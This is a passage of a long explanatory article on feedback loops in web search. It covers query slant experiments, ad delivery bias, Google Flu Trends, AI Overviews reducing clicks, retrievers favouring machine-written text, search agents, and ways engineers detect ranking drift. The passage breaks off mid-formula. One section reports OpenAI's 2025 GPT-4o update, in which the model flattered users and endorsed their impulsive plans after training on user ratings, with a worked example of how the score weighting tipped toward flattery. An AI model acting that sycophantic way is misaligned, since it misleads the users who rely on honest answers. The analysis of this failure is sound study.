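In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects and wrote a query they would use to learn more about each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way the queries leaned. In six further experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 other people one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". These people searched Google with their query and then gave their opinion. Because the assignment was random, differences in opinion afterwards came from the search.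 The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' average opinions, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Subject | Queries that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and query | Effect of the assigned query on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
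| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Beliefs account for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in how queries lean (the squared correlations), but once people have a one-sided query, the results can change their opinions a lot. In a check with 251 people, the researchers told participants that they were seeing the results for different caffeine queries but showed everyone the same page. Opinions didn't differ between the groups, so the effect came from the results rather than the wording of the query.

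People mostly don't seem to slant their queries toward their beliefs on purpose. When 713 participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation between their beliefs and their queries was 0.34, yet only 8% said they had written the query to confirm what they believed. Slanted queries also occur outside experiments. Of the 73 most common Google queries about caffeine, 26% leaned one way.

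A search can also affect what people do afterwards. In a laboratory, 346 students in the Netherlands looked up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up the benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

One study traced how people's beliefs shape their queries and how the results then shape their beliefs. Half of its 751 participants searched with their own query about caffeine, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point on the belief scale before the search predicted 0.64 extra points afterwards for people who used their own query, and 0.55 for those who used the broad one. The difference is statistically significant but modest. The researchers estimate that the slant of people's own queries accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64,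 or about 7%, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

Leung and Urminsky then looked for ways to weaken the effect. A second search didn't help in a small study of 130 people. Asking people before the search to imagine the results of the opposite query reduced the gap between the two groups' opinions by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points. The researchers had more success with their own search engine, which secretly showed some users broader results than they had asked for. They tested it in an experiment on age and thinking ability with 770 usable responses, where a higher rating meant a more favourable view of how thinking changes with age. The average rating was 3.88 among people who saw results from both sides and 3.28 among people who saw the results of their own queries. The experiment doesn't establish which view was more accurate.

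Both groups found their results about equally useful and relevant. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to show broader results, but it also means satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal when results are too narrow. If people who search for "caffeine health risks" click on pages about risks, a system that learns from clicks will treat those pages as good answers. They are good answers to that query, but the clicks give the system no signal to add a page about benefits.

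### Yes-or-no health questions

Ryen White of Microsoft looked for a similar problem in everyday searches. For *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), he studied yes-or-no health questions, such as whether a remedy helps with an illness. He combined a survey of searchers, human labels of which answer each result supported, and a large search engine log. Physicians supplied the correct answers.

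The engine favoured "yes" whether or not it was true, and searchers also preferred "yes" more than the physicians' answers justified. About half of the answers they settled on were wrong, which is no better than chance. Some of these people may have remained unconvinced, because a log records which pages people chose but not what they believed after reading them.

White's study covers how results affect searchers' choices and how searchers' preferences affect their clicks. If the engine learned from those clicks, the bias in its results and the bias in its searchers could reinforce each other. But the results could be biased for other reasons. For example, people are more tempted to write and link to a page that says a remedy works than one that says it doesn't. Both biases appear in the log at the same time, so we can't tell from the log whether either one made the other grow.

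### Advertisements about arrests

Sometimes a result is about a person other than the searcher. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Latanya Sweeney (2013) searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. Earlier studies had found that the first names she used were given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Many searches produced ads from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some had neutral wording, while others read, for example, "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?"

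On Reuters.com, 60% of the company's 488 advertisements for names associated with Black people contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% of 638 for names associated with white people. On Google.com, 92% of 366 advertisements for Black-associated names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% of 66 for white-associated names. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

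Learning from clicks could produce this pattern without anyone intending it. An advertiser can give Google several versions of an advertisement for the same search. Suppose 1.1% of people click the arrest version after searching for "DeShawn" and 1% click the neutral one, while for "Jill" the figures are reversed. A system that always showed the more popular version would then show the arrest version on every search for "DeShawn" and the neutral one on every search for "Jill", despite the tiny difference in clicks. A system that favoured the popular version less strongly would produce results closer to Sweeney's figures.

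The company's account is compatible with this. It said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If so, the difference between first names must have arisen later, and clicks are an obvious possible cause. But Sweeney could see only which advertisements appeared, not the clicks or the texts and bids the company had submitted, and the company had good reason to deny choosing texts by race. Some names also broke the pattern. Dustin, a name associated with white people, got the arrest version in 38 of 47 advertisements on Reuters.com, which could reflect the habits of people who search for Dustins or something in the company's campaign. Sweeney's study shows the disparity but can't identify its cause, and it didn't test whether readers thought worse of the people named.

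### What people choose for themselves

Ronald Robertson and colleagues found that people chose to engage with more partisan news than Google showed them, whereas the evidence so far might suggest that search engines push people steadily towards one side. For their study, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (*Nature*, 2023), about 1,000 volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. It recorded which websites Google showed them and which they visited, and the researchers compared these records with the volunteers' political views.

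In both years, people chose more news that matched their politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them, both in the results they clicked and in their browsing as a whole. The imbalance therefore came mainly from the users' own choices. It also counts against the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which an engine returns whatever its users click, because Google's results should then have come closer to its users' tastes.

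This is some of the best evidence on the question because it covers results that real people saw during their own searches. But people who agree to install such an extension may not be typical, and a few months of browsing can't show whether years of earlier results had helped form their tastes. The volunteers also wrote their own queries, so their results already reflected some of their choices. This fits with Leung and Urminsky's findings, since a one-sided question can lead to a one-sided page of results without any personalisation.

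### Measuring flu with a changing instrument

Changes in searchers' behaviour also affect anyone who uses query data to measure events outside the search engine. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used the number of certain searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. It was meant to be faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which take a week or two to appear.

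In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues explained what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and at one point in winter 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's slightly outdated numbers would have been more accurate.

One reason was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 and 2012 it began to suggest additional search terms and to list possible diagnoses when people typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Suppose 1,000 people have flu and each makes two searches about it, so a model learns to estimate cases by dividing the number of searches by two. Google then adds a link to a related search, and half of them click it. The model now counts 2,500 searches and estimates 1,250 cases, although nobody else has fallen ill.

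Lazer and colleagues couldn't turn off the new features to see how much of the error they caused. Alarming news reports probably also led healthy people to search for flu, and the original model had weaknesses. Google's engineers had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by coincidence. The paper's general point is that the company running a search engine partly creates the behaviour it records, and this doesn't depend on how large each cause was.

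The same problem can affect the engine's own training data. A table of 13 months of searches may include data from before and after a design change. If a new link doubles searches for flu remedies, autocomplete may treat the increase as a rise in demand, as with the marathon rumour.

### Has anyone seen the full circle?

No published study seems to have followed the full loop in a live web search engine, from a change in results to a change in what people believe or want, then to their queries and clicks, and finally to new results based on what the engine learned from them. Some papers still describe the loop as established. *Towards a Framework for Harm Prevention in Web Search* (Zimmerman, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) states that the biases of searchers and search systems "form a feedback loop" that changes both, but it is a position paper that relies on other people's research rather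 than new data. It also suggests that the loop could do good if some users had tools that helped them search more carefully, because the engine would learn from their choices and everyone else might benefit.

Several studies cover part of this feedback loop on a working search engine. At the Cornell library, Radlinski and Joachims completed one round of learning from clicks and measured whether the ranking improved, but not whether its users changed. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used a browser extension to rearrange people's Google results and measured the effect on clicks. They didn't study whether those clicks then changed Google's ranking.

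How much the missing steps matter depends on the strength of the whole chain. Suppose a change in results comes back, after one trip round the circle, as a further change $g$ times as large. The total change is then

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

times the original one, as long as $g$ is below 1. In the magazine example $g$ is 0.25, so a natural difference of 20 points from an even split grows to 26.7. If a change in results moves beliefs half as far, beliefs move queries a fifth as far, and queries move results half as far, then $g$ is only 0.05 and the loop adds about 5%. If $g$ is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else stops it.

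The experiments can't provide these numbers, because they used different topics, scales and participants. They do suggest that at least one step in the chain is weak, since people's beliefs only slightly influenced how their queries leaned. A weak loop can still have a large effect when two pages are almost tied, because a small change is enough to reverse their order and position bias can then preserve the new order.

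A search company could measure this feedback loop directly by running two copies of its ranking system for several months, each learning only from its own randomly chosen users. It would start one copy with slightly different results and see whether the difference between the two copies' results grew or shrank. It would then have to show both groups the same results for a while, as Google's advertising researchers did, to find out whether the users themselves had changed.

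## What changes when the engine writes the answer

Since May 2024, Google has shown AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model, above the links for many searches in the United States. By early 2025, it offered them in more than 100 countries. Each one links to a few web pages. AI Mode, a newer feature, turns the search into a conversation. People who get their answer this way often click nothing, so the engine has less behaviour to learn from. Language models have also written some of the pages that the engine retrieves.

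### From retrieved pages to an answer

A language model predicts likely text from what it learned in training. On its own, it has no information about later events, and some of the fluent text it produces is false. Search companies reduce both problems through grounding, which means giving the model fresh text to work from. If someone asks when they can drive home across the marathon route, the system retrieves pages about road closures and adds passages from them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer with links to its sources. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) found that grounding makes answers more recent and more accurate but doesn't eliminate all false statements.

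The model can draw only on the pages that the ranking supplies, so the behaviour of earlier users still matters. Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which is based mainly on RankEmbed, the ranking model trained on search logs and raters' scores. Search Engine Journal quotes the court's finding that FastSearch is quicker than ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, and that its results are of lower quality. A pattern that RankEmbed learned from clicks can therefore affect which pages a language model is given, even if nobody clicks on those pages again.

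Google offers FastSearch to other companies through its cloud service, Vertex, but doesn't use FastSearch results on its own results page. AI Overviews appear on that page, so the finding about FastSearch doesn't establish which ranking selects their sources.

User behaviour could also enter through the training of the language model. Google considered training its base Gemini models on queries and clicks but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Its search team trains those models further for use in search, and Mehta said there was sparse evidence that this further training uses data on user behaviour.

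Google also uses behaviour to judge whether AI Overviews work. Mehta noted that Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the feature arrived, and thought it might have strengthened Google's position. Elizabeth Reid (2025) likewise wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier and searching more than ever. But people also search more when the first results don't help, as the Bing fault showed.

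### How far clicks have fallen

In July 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, published *Google users are less likely to click on links*, based on the browsing of 900 American adults. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) describe the same data more fully in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The participants belonged to a panel recruited by postal address to make it representative. They installed software that recorded their browsing throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages.

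About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Some of this gap could come from differences in the queries themselves, since long queries and questions are more likely to produce an overview. Chapekis and colleagues used a statistical model to account for this and for each person's habits. In the model, an overview roughly halves the odds of a click for the shortest queries, and the difference shrinks as queries get longer. For queries that begin with a question word, most of the link between overviews and ending the session disappears, perhaps because people who ask a simple question tend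 to leave once they have the answer, with or without an overview.

Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They had to reconstruct what people had seen by rerunning the searches on 10 and 11 April, when Google may have shown overviews for different queries. Misclassifying searches in this way would usually make the gap look smaller than it was. The figures for ended sessions are rough, because leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending a session.

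Google rejected the findings, saying Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. In August, Google added that the total unpaid clicks it sent to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out that the company hadn't explained what that meant.

Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. If overviews caused the whole gap in Pew's data, so that without them people would have clicked on 15% of those visits too, then clicks per search fell by about 8%. Searches would have had to grow by about 9% to keep total clicks stable. That is well above the 1.5% to 2% that Mehta mentioned, but Mehta's figure covers only the United States, and Google's total may include growth elsewhere.

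A field experiment has since provided much stronger causal evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website for research participants, and had them install a Chrome extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. Each person took part for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

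About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who could see the overview averaged 0.38 clicks on unpaid links per search, and people whose extension hid it averaged 0.61. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the groups were alike. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and found that overviews increased the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change.

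The number of searches didn't change either, which counts against the idea that overviews make up for lost clicks by leading people to search more. But two weeks may be too short for people to discover new uses for a search engine. The participants were also fairly active desktop users who had agreed to install tracking software, so the 42% and the 39.8% may not hold for people searching on their phones.

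Traffic to Wikipedia fell less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, before and after Google introduced overviews in the United States. Germany and France didn't yet have them by default. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

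Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole drop relative to German Wikipedia, their visits fell by about 14%. Many of their searches wouldn't have produced an overview, so the effect on those that did was probably larger. But this comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment, because anything else that affected readers of English Wikipedia more than others in 2024, such as faster adoption of chatbots, would look like an effect of the overviews.

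Broader figures are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure includes searches that people abandoned for a better query, and searches that Google had long answered with a weather panel or a calculator. The article also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews.

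### What a missing click can mean

An overview at the top of the page makes a search without a click even more ambiguous. The person may have found the answer there, or never scrolled far enough to see a link they would have liked. They may also have accepted a wrong answer, and the log wouldn't show that it was wrong. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Desheng Hu and others, who found overviews on 84% of results pages for searches about pregnancy and baby care. The advice was sometimes inconsistent and often lacked medical warnings.

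Reid has argued that most of the lost clicks had little value. In a 2026 interview reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said AI mainly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves. Google says it now sends websites slightly more quality clicks, which it defines as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return.

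Agarwal and Sen found no difference between their groups in how long people stayed on the websites they opened or how often they left immediately. If overviews had removed mainly the short visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Their surveys also found no difference in how easy people felt it was to find information. The survey result suggests that most of the extra searches without clicks weren't failures and that the overviews didn't make searching noticeably better, but it can't show whether the answers were right.

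An engine that still learns from clicks on these pages may draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose the city's road closure notice has a relevance of 0.6 and a runner's blog has 0.4. An overview can easily reproduce the list of streets from the notice, but not the blog's account of what the hills are like. If the overview satisfies a share $s$ of the people who would have clicked the notice, and nobody who wanted the blog, then the notice's relevance, as estimated from clicks corrected for position, falls below the blog's when

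$$0.6(1-s) < 0.4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The overviews in the experiment removed nearly 40% of clicks on average, so an overview wouldn't have to be unusually good to push a page down the ranking. The map panel described earlier could do the same to pages with maps, but an overview may push down the page that supplied its answer. If the same ranking selects the overview's sources, the notice may no longer be among them. The overview would then get worse, people would go back to clicking the notice, and it would rise again.

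This example is hypothetical, and engineers could avoid the problem by ignoring clicks from pages with an overview. In the 2026 experiment, however, that would have meant discarding 42% of searches. The remaining searches would also have been a poor sample, with too many short queries and too few of the long questions for which engines most need data.

Position correction becomes harder too. A long answer at the top pushes every link down, so the chance that someone looks at the first link is no longer the same on all pages. Agarwal and Sen found that the overview affected clicks mostly when it was at the top of the page, and that the first three links gained the most clicks when the extension removed it. Those links get the most clicks anyway, so this doesn't show that the overview took a larger share of attention from them than from lower links. Engineers would have to measure examination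 probabilities separately for pages with and without an overview, and probably for overviews of different lengths.

### Machine-written pages in the index

What an engine can retrieve depends on what people and machines keep publishing. If websites lose visitors, their owners have less reason to write new pages, but the effect varies between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a 2026 study by Zhang and others, which found that Reddit communities got more comments after appearing in AI Overviews. Reddit is one of the sources that overviews cite most often, so it may have gained readers who wouldn't have seen it otherwise.

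Language models make it easy to produce pages, and some ranking models seem to rank these pages above ones written by people. Dai and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 and called it source bias. They had a language model, Llama 2, rewrite passages written by people while keeping the meaning the same, then ran searches on a collection containing both versions. They tested neural retrievers, which, like RankEmbed, turn queries and pages into lists of numbers and compare them. The retrievers tended to rank the rewritten version higher.

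Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with four retrievers. All four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large public collection of queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore also tested two retrievers, Contriever and E5, before and after such training. The table gives the share of queries for which each version of the relevant passage came first.

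| Retriever and test questions | Human-written, before | Machine-written, before | Human-written, after | Machine-written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 27.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Contriever, general questions | 23.5% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, scientific claims | 5.3% | 20.3% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| E5, general questions | 33.2% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 35.1% |

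Before the training, the retrievers favored human text in three of the four cases, but afterwards they favored machine text in all four. E5 already strongly favored machine text on scientific claims, and the training weakened that bias. E5's training also included data other than MS MARCO, so its results are less clear than Contriever's.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 collections of texts. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every collection, though not all the differences were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. After Huang and colleagues trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, the three favoured machine-written text in 38 of 42 tests. The machine-written passages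 were often shorter, but making them longer didn't remove the preference.

Huang and colleagues think the labelled examples are the cause. Passages that people had marked as relevant were somewhat more fluent than the rest of the collection and used slightly more specific words. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever that learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will therefore score machine text higher, even though nobody asked the labellers which kind they preferred.

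It's less clear which features of the text matter. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring perplexity with the retrievers themselves, and it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that more predictable passages got higher scores, but the correlations between perplexity and score were between −0.02 and −0.03, far too weak to explain much on their own. They reduced the bias by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages were equally fluent, or by removing the part of a retriever's numbers that captures differences in fluency.

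These tests compare two versions of the same passage, so the retriever has few other differences to rank them by. A web search engine also uses links, clicks and the site's reputation, so the bias probably matters most when two pages are otherwise nearly tied. RankEmbed learns from clicks and raters' scores and could learn the same shortcut from them, but these experiments didn't test it.

The preference could also reinforce itself. In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues simulated this by having language models answer questions from retrieved passages, adding the answers to the collection, and repeating the process. Machine-written text filled a growing share of the top results. Finding correct passages became easier at first and then harder, while the accuracy of the final answers stayed fairly stable. An engineer who checked only the answers could have missed the change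 in the sources.

The simulation added machine text far faster than the web does and had no spam filters or new human writing, so it can't predict how quickly real results will change. Training could also strengthen the loop. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on machine-written passages, the retrievers developed a strong bias toward such text. If machine text fills the top results, and engineers train the next ranking model on clicks on those results, the new model may learn the same bias even if users don't prefer machine text.

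### Learning from ratings

When clicks are scarce, a company can ask people to rate the answer instead, but this can go wrong too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its assistant ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT is an assistant rather than a ranking of web pages, but this is a rare case in which a company publicly explained how user feedback had contributed to a change it didn't want.

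Companies train assistants partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

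A small example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose an honest answer to a business plan scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If users' ratings have a weight of $w$ relative to the main score, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6 + 0.8w > 0.8 + 0.6w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 1.$$

The honest answer still wins at a weight of 0.9 but loses at 1.1. Engineers who raise the weight gradually might see nothing wrong until the honest answer loses. Other changes that lower the main score's influence would have the same effect, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

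OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the good results. The user trial was a particularly weak check because the users shared the preference that had helped cause the problem.

The episode isn't quite drift as defined here, since OpenAI deliberately added the new score and withdrew the update within days. Many people also noticed the flattery at once. A search engine that trained its answers on similar ratings might change more slowly, for instance by becoming a little more likely to confirm whatever a question assumes. As with the one-sided searches about caffeine, users would be satisfied with the results and wouldn't report a problem.

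### When the searcher is a program

Language models search as well as write answers, sometimes by sending queries to a service such as Vertex and sometimes by operating a browser for someone. A program that does this is called an agent. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel near the marathon's finish line, it may run several searches and open a dozen pages, but the person sees only its recommendation.

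An agent's clicks mean something different from a person's. Suppose 100 people search for a hotel, and 40 click one page and 20 click another. If 50 agents also search and each opens both pages to compare them, the totals become 90 and 70. People clicked the first page twice as often as the second, but in the log it has only about 1.3 times as many clicks. If each agent had opened only the top result, the agents would have reinforced the existing order. The log also doesn't record which of the opened pages an agent used, unless the agent books there.

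Agents are easy to separate from people when the two reach a search engine in different ways. A company that sells search results to software developers can keep those queries out of its public website's log. Separation is harder when an agent uses a person's own browser, because the location, device and account are the person's. An agent may be detectable because it clicks too quickly or never moves the cursor, but its developers can change that, sometimes just to stop websites from blocking it. Deleting suspected agents' queries would also remove evidence of real demand, because a person who sends an agent to find a hotel does want a hotel.

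The browsing studies can't show how common such agents are, because they recruited people and recorded whatever happened in their browsers. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment shows how easily software on a person's computer can change what they see or where their searches go. Their extension removed the overview after Google had sent the page, so Google's own log may have recorded an answer that the person never saw. In a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode instead. Many participants dropped out, and many others installed more extensions to get around the change. For all of these people, the search engine's log would have been a poor record of what they saw and wanted to see.

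## How engineers can detect and reverse drift

In the two-page example, page A stays above the better page B. Engineers see no reason to worry in the live figures, because the log is biased towards whichever page is on top. To notice the mistake, engineers need grades that don't depend on clicks, or a comparison in which they deliberately change what people see.

Google's engineers knew that figures from live traffic had limits. *Ranking for Research*, an internal presentation, calls the association between users' behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous" and says that engineers need a lot of traffic to draw conclusions. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* dates the presentation to November 2018.

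In slides disclosed for the trial, Google (2023) describes how its engineers translate clicks, swipes and pauses into "guesses" about which parts of a results page were good. According to the speaker's notes, reproduced by Search Engine Land, the engineers start with a small set of results they already know to be good or bad, see how people behaved with each, and look for the same behaviour in the rest of the log. For example, someone who clicks three results has probably typed a hard query, and all three are likely to be poor. Such a pattern can go out of date. If people get used to opening several good pages to compare them, the engine will count those clicks as signs of failure until engineers check the pattern against new examples.

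### Grades that don't come from clicks

Engineers can keep a fixed set of queries with graded pages and recalculate nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, whenever they retrain a model. If the new model moves a spam site to the top for many of these queries, the score drops immediately, even if many people click the site. Slow changes are easier to miss because the queries and grades become outdated and newer pages have no grade. If engineers count ungraded pages as bad, a ranking loses points for including an excellent new page, but if they skip ungraded pages, the score doesn't reflect terrible new ones.

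The score is also less independent if the ranking has learned from similar grades. In slides for the trial, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed several Google models, including RankBrain and DeepRank, that engineers had fine-tuned on data from human raters. Such a model can learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement, and then get high scores from raters who make the same mistakes. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping some graded queries out of training. The Department also argued that evaluating results on mobile phones understated Bing's quality, so the way raters see the results may matter too.

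Rating current results for current queries keeps engineers from relying on outdated ratings, but they need many ratings to notice a small decline. If the share of top results that are good falls from 80% to 78%, they need about 6,500 ratings from before the fall and another 6,500 from after it. That gives them an 80% chance of noticing the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Checking each of 50 topics separately in each of 20 languages would take 1,000 times as many ratings.

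Raters' standards can also change from year to year, so engineers can save old results pages and ask raters to compare them with new ones, without saying which is which. This works for queries whose best answer hasn't changed, such as how to tune a piano. It doesn't work for queries like the marathon route, where raters should prefer the new results because last year's are out of date.

### Why a short test misses a slow loop

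In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign some users to a new system and others to the old one, then compare the two groups. The comparison is good evidence of a change's immediate effect, but the fault at Bing and the study of Google's advertisements showed that immediate effects can mislead.

A short test measures how people respond to a change, but it is particularly bad at detecting a feedback loop, because the new clicks have hardly begun to influence the ranking. If engineers try a change on 1% of users for two weeks, and both groups' results depend on the same 13-month table of clicks, the test group's clicks make up only about 0.035% of the table. If the change goes live for everyone, clicks made under it will fill the whole table within 13 months.

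Running the test longer doesn't help if both groups' systems learn from the same data. In the two-page example, suppose an old system starts with A on top, a new one starts with B on top, and each serves half the users. The table gives the clicks from 100 searches in each group.

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, A on top | 36 | 27 |
| New system, B on top | 18 | 54 |
| Shared log | 54 | 81 |

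If the old system ranks by total clicks in the shared log, it will now put B on top as well. Users originally clicked 72 times per 100 searches on the new system and 63 times on the old one, but this difference disappears. Engineers may conclude that the new system is no better, even though the old one learned the right order from the clicks of the new system's users.

The result depends on the sizes of the groups. If fewer than a fifth of users are on the new system, the shared log still favours A. If the new system also learns from that log, it may move A back to the top, in which case the engineers again see no difference.

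Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this problem symbiosis bias. They examined an experiment on a large recommender system that boosted recently published items in some countries. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the boosted content was higher where users had previously consumed more of the same items as users in the boosted countries. This suggests that data crossed between the groups, although countries with similar tastes might have picked up the same new items for other reasons.

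*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines what engineers want to measure as the difference between giving everyone the new system and giving everyone the old one. Engineers can estimate this more closely by training each system only on its own group's data, but a system that learns from 1% of users may do badly just because it has so little data. They can instead use two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the comparison, though both systems will still have less data than after a full launch.

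Brennan and colleagues also tested assigning clusters of similar users to the same system, so that less of the useful data crosses between groups. All the designs they simulated reduced the bias, but each had drawbacks. For search, they cite Musgrave and others, who assign queries rather than users to systems. This suits a click table, because each query's clicks then affect only one system. It would protect a trained model less well, since what the model learns from "boston marathon" can also change its results for "boston cream pie".

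### Interleaving and holdbacks

Interleaving merges the results of two ranking systems into one list and compares the clicks on each system's results. The tests in Dortmund and at the Cornell library worked this way. In a common version, a coin toss decides which system goes first, and the systems then take turns, each adding its highest-ranked result that isn't already in the list.

If one system ranks result A higher and the other ranks result B higher, each result appears on top in half of the searches. In 200 searches, the system that ranks A higher gets credit for 36 clicks when A is on top and 18 when A is second, a total of 54. The system that ranks B higher gets credit for 54 clicks when B is on top and 27 when B is second, a total of 81, so it wins the comparison. Position doesn't favour either system, because each result is on top equally often.

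*Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) combines evidence from earlier studies and two major commercial search engines on how well interleaving agrees with other evaluation methods. The main advantage of interleaving, which mixes two systems' results in one list, is that it needs less data than an A/B test. The same person chooses between both systems' results, so differences between people matter less. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. These were shopping searches, so the gain may differ for web search.

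Interleaving two recent systems won't reveal drift that both have inherited. Engineers can compare today's system with a copy from a year ago, but the result still depends on clicks, and the headline page about road closures could get more clicks than the city's notice. Feedback loops can also affect these tests. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) analyses a related design for online marketplaces, which changes how sellers' items are treated, and proves that it underestimates the effect of a new ranking algorithm when there is a feedback loop. The paper proposes checking whether the averages shift during the experiment, which would suggest that the groups are affecting each other.

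For longer comparisons, engineers can use a holdback, a small share of traffic kept on an older or frozen system. After a year, the holdback and the live system differ because of deliberate changes as well as drift, so engineers can't attribute the whole difference to drift. To separate the causes, they could give the holdback every deliberate improvement but stop its click tables and trained weights from updating. The remaining difference would come mostly from what the live system had learned.

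Engineers can compare the live search engine with a holdback, a frozen copy that still serves some users, but some of what the live system has learned since the freeze is useful. A system frozen in 2019 would have handled COVID searches badly, which could hide its better results for piano tuners. Engineers therefore need to compare topics separately. They also need raters to judge both systems' results instead of comparing clicks, because the live system has learned to attract clicks. A holdback is expensive to maintain, and some users get outdated results for months. It also isn't fully isolated from the live system, because publishers write for the live ranking and both systems retrieve what they publish.

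### Swapping two results

The most direct way to check whether A should rank above B is to swap them for some searches and compare their click rates at rank 1, which are 36% for A and 54% for B.

The number of searches they need in each order is approximately

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

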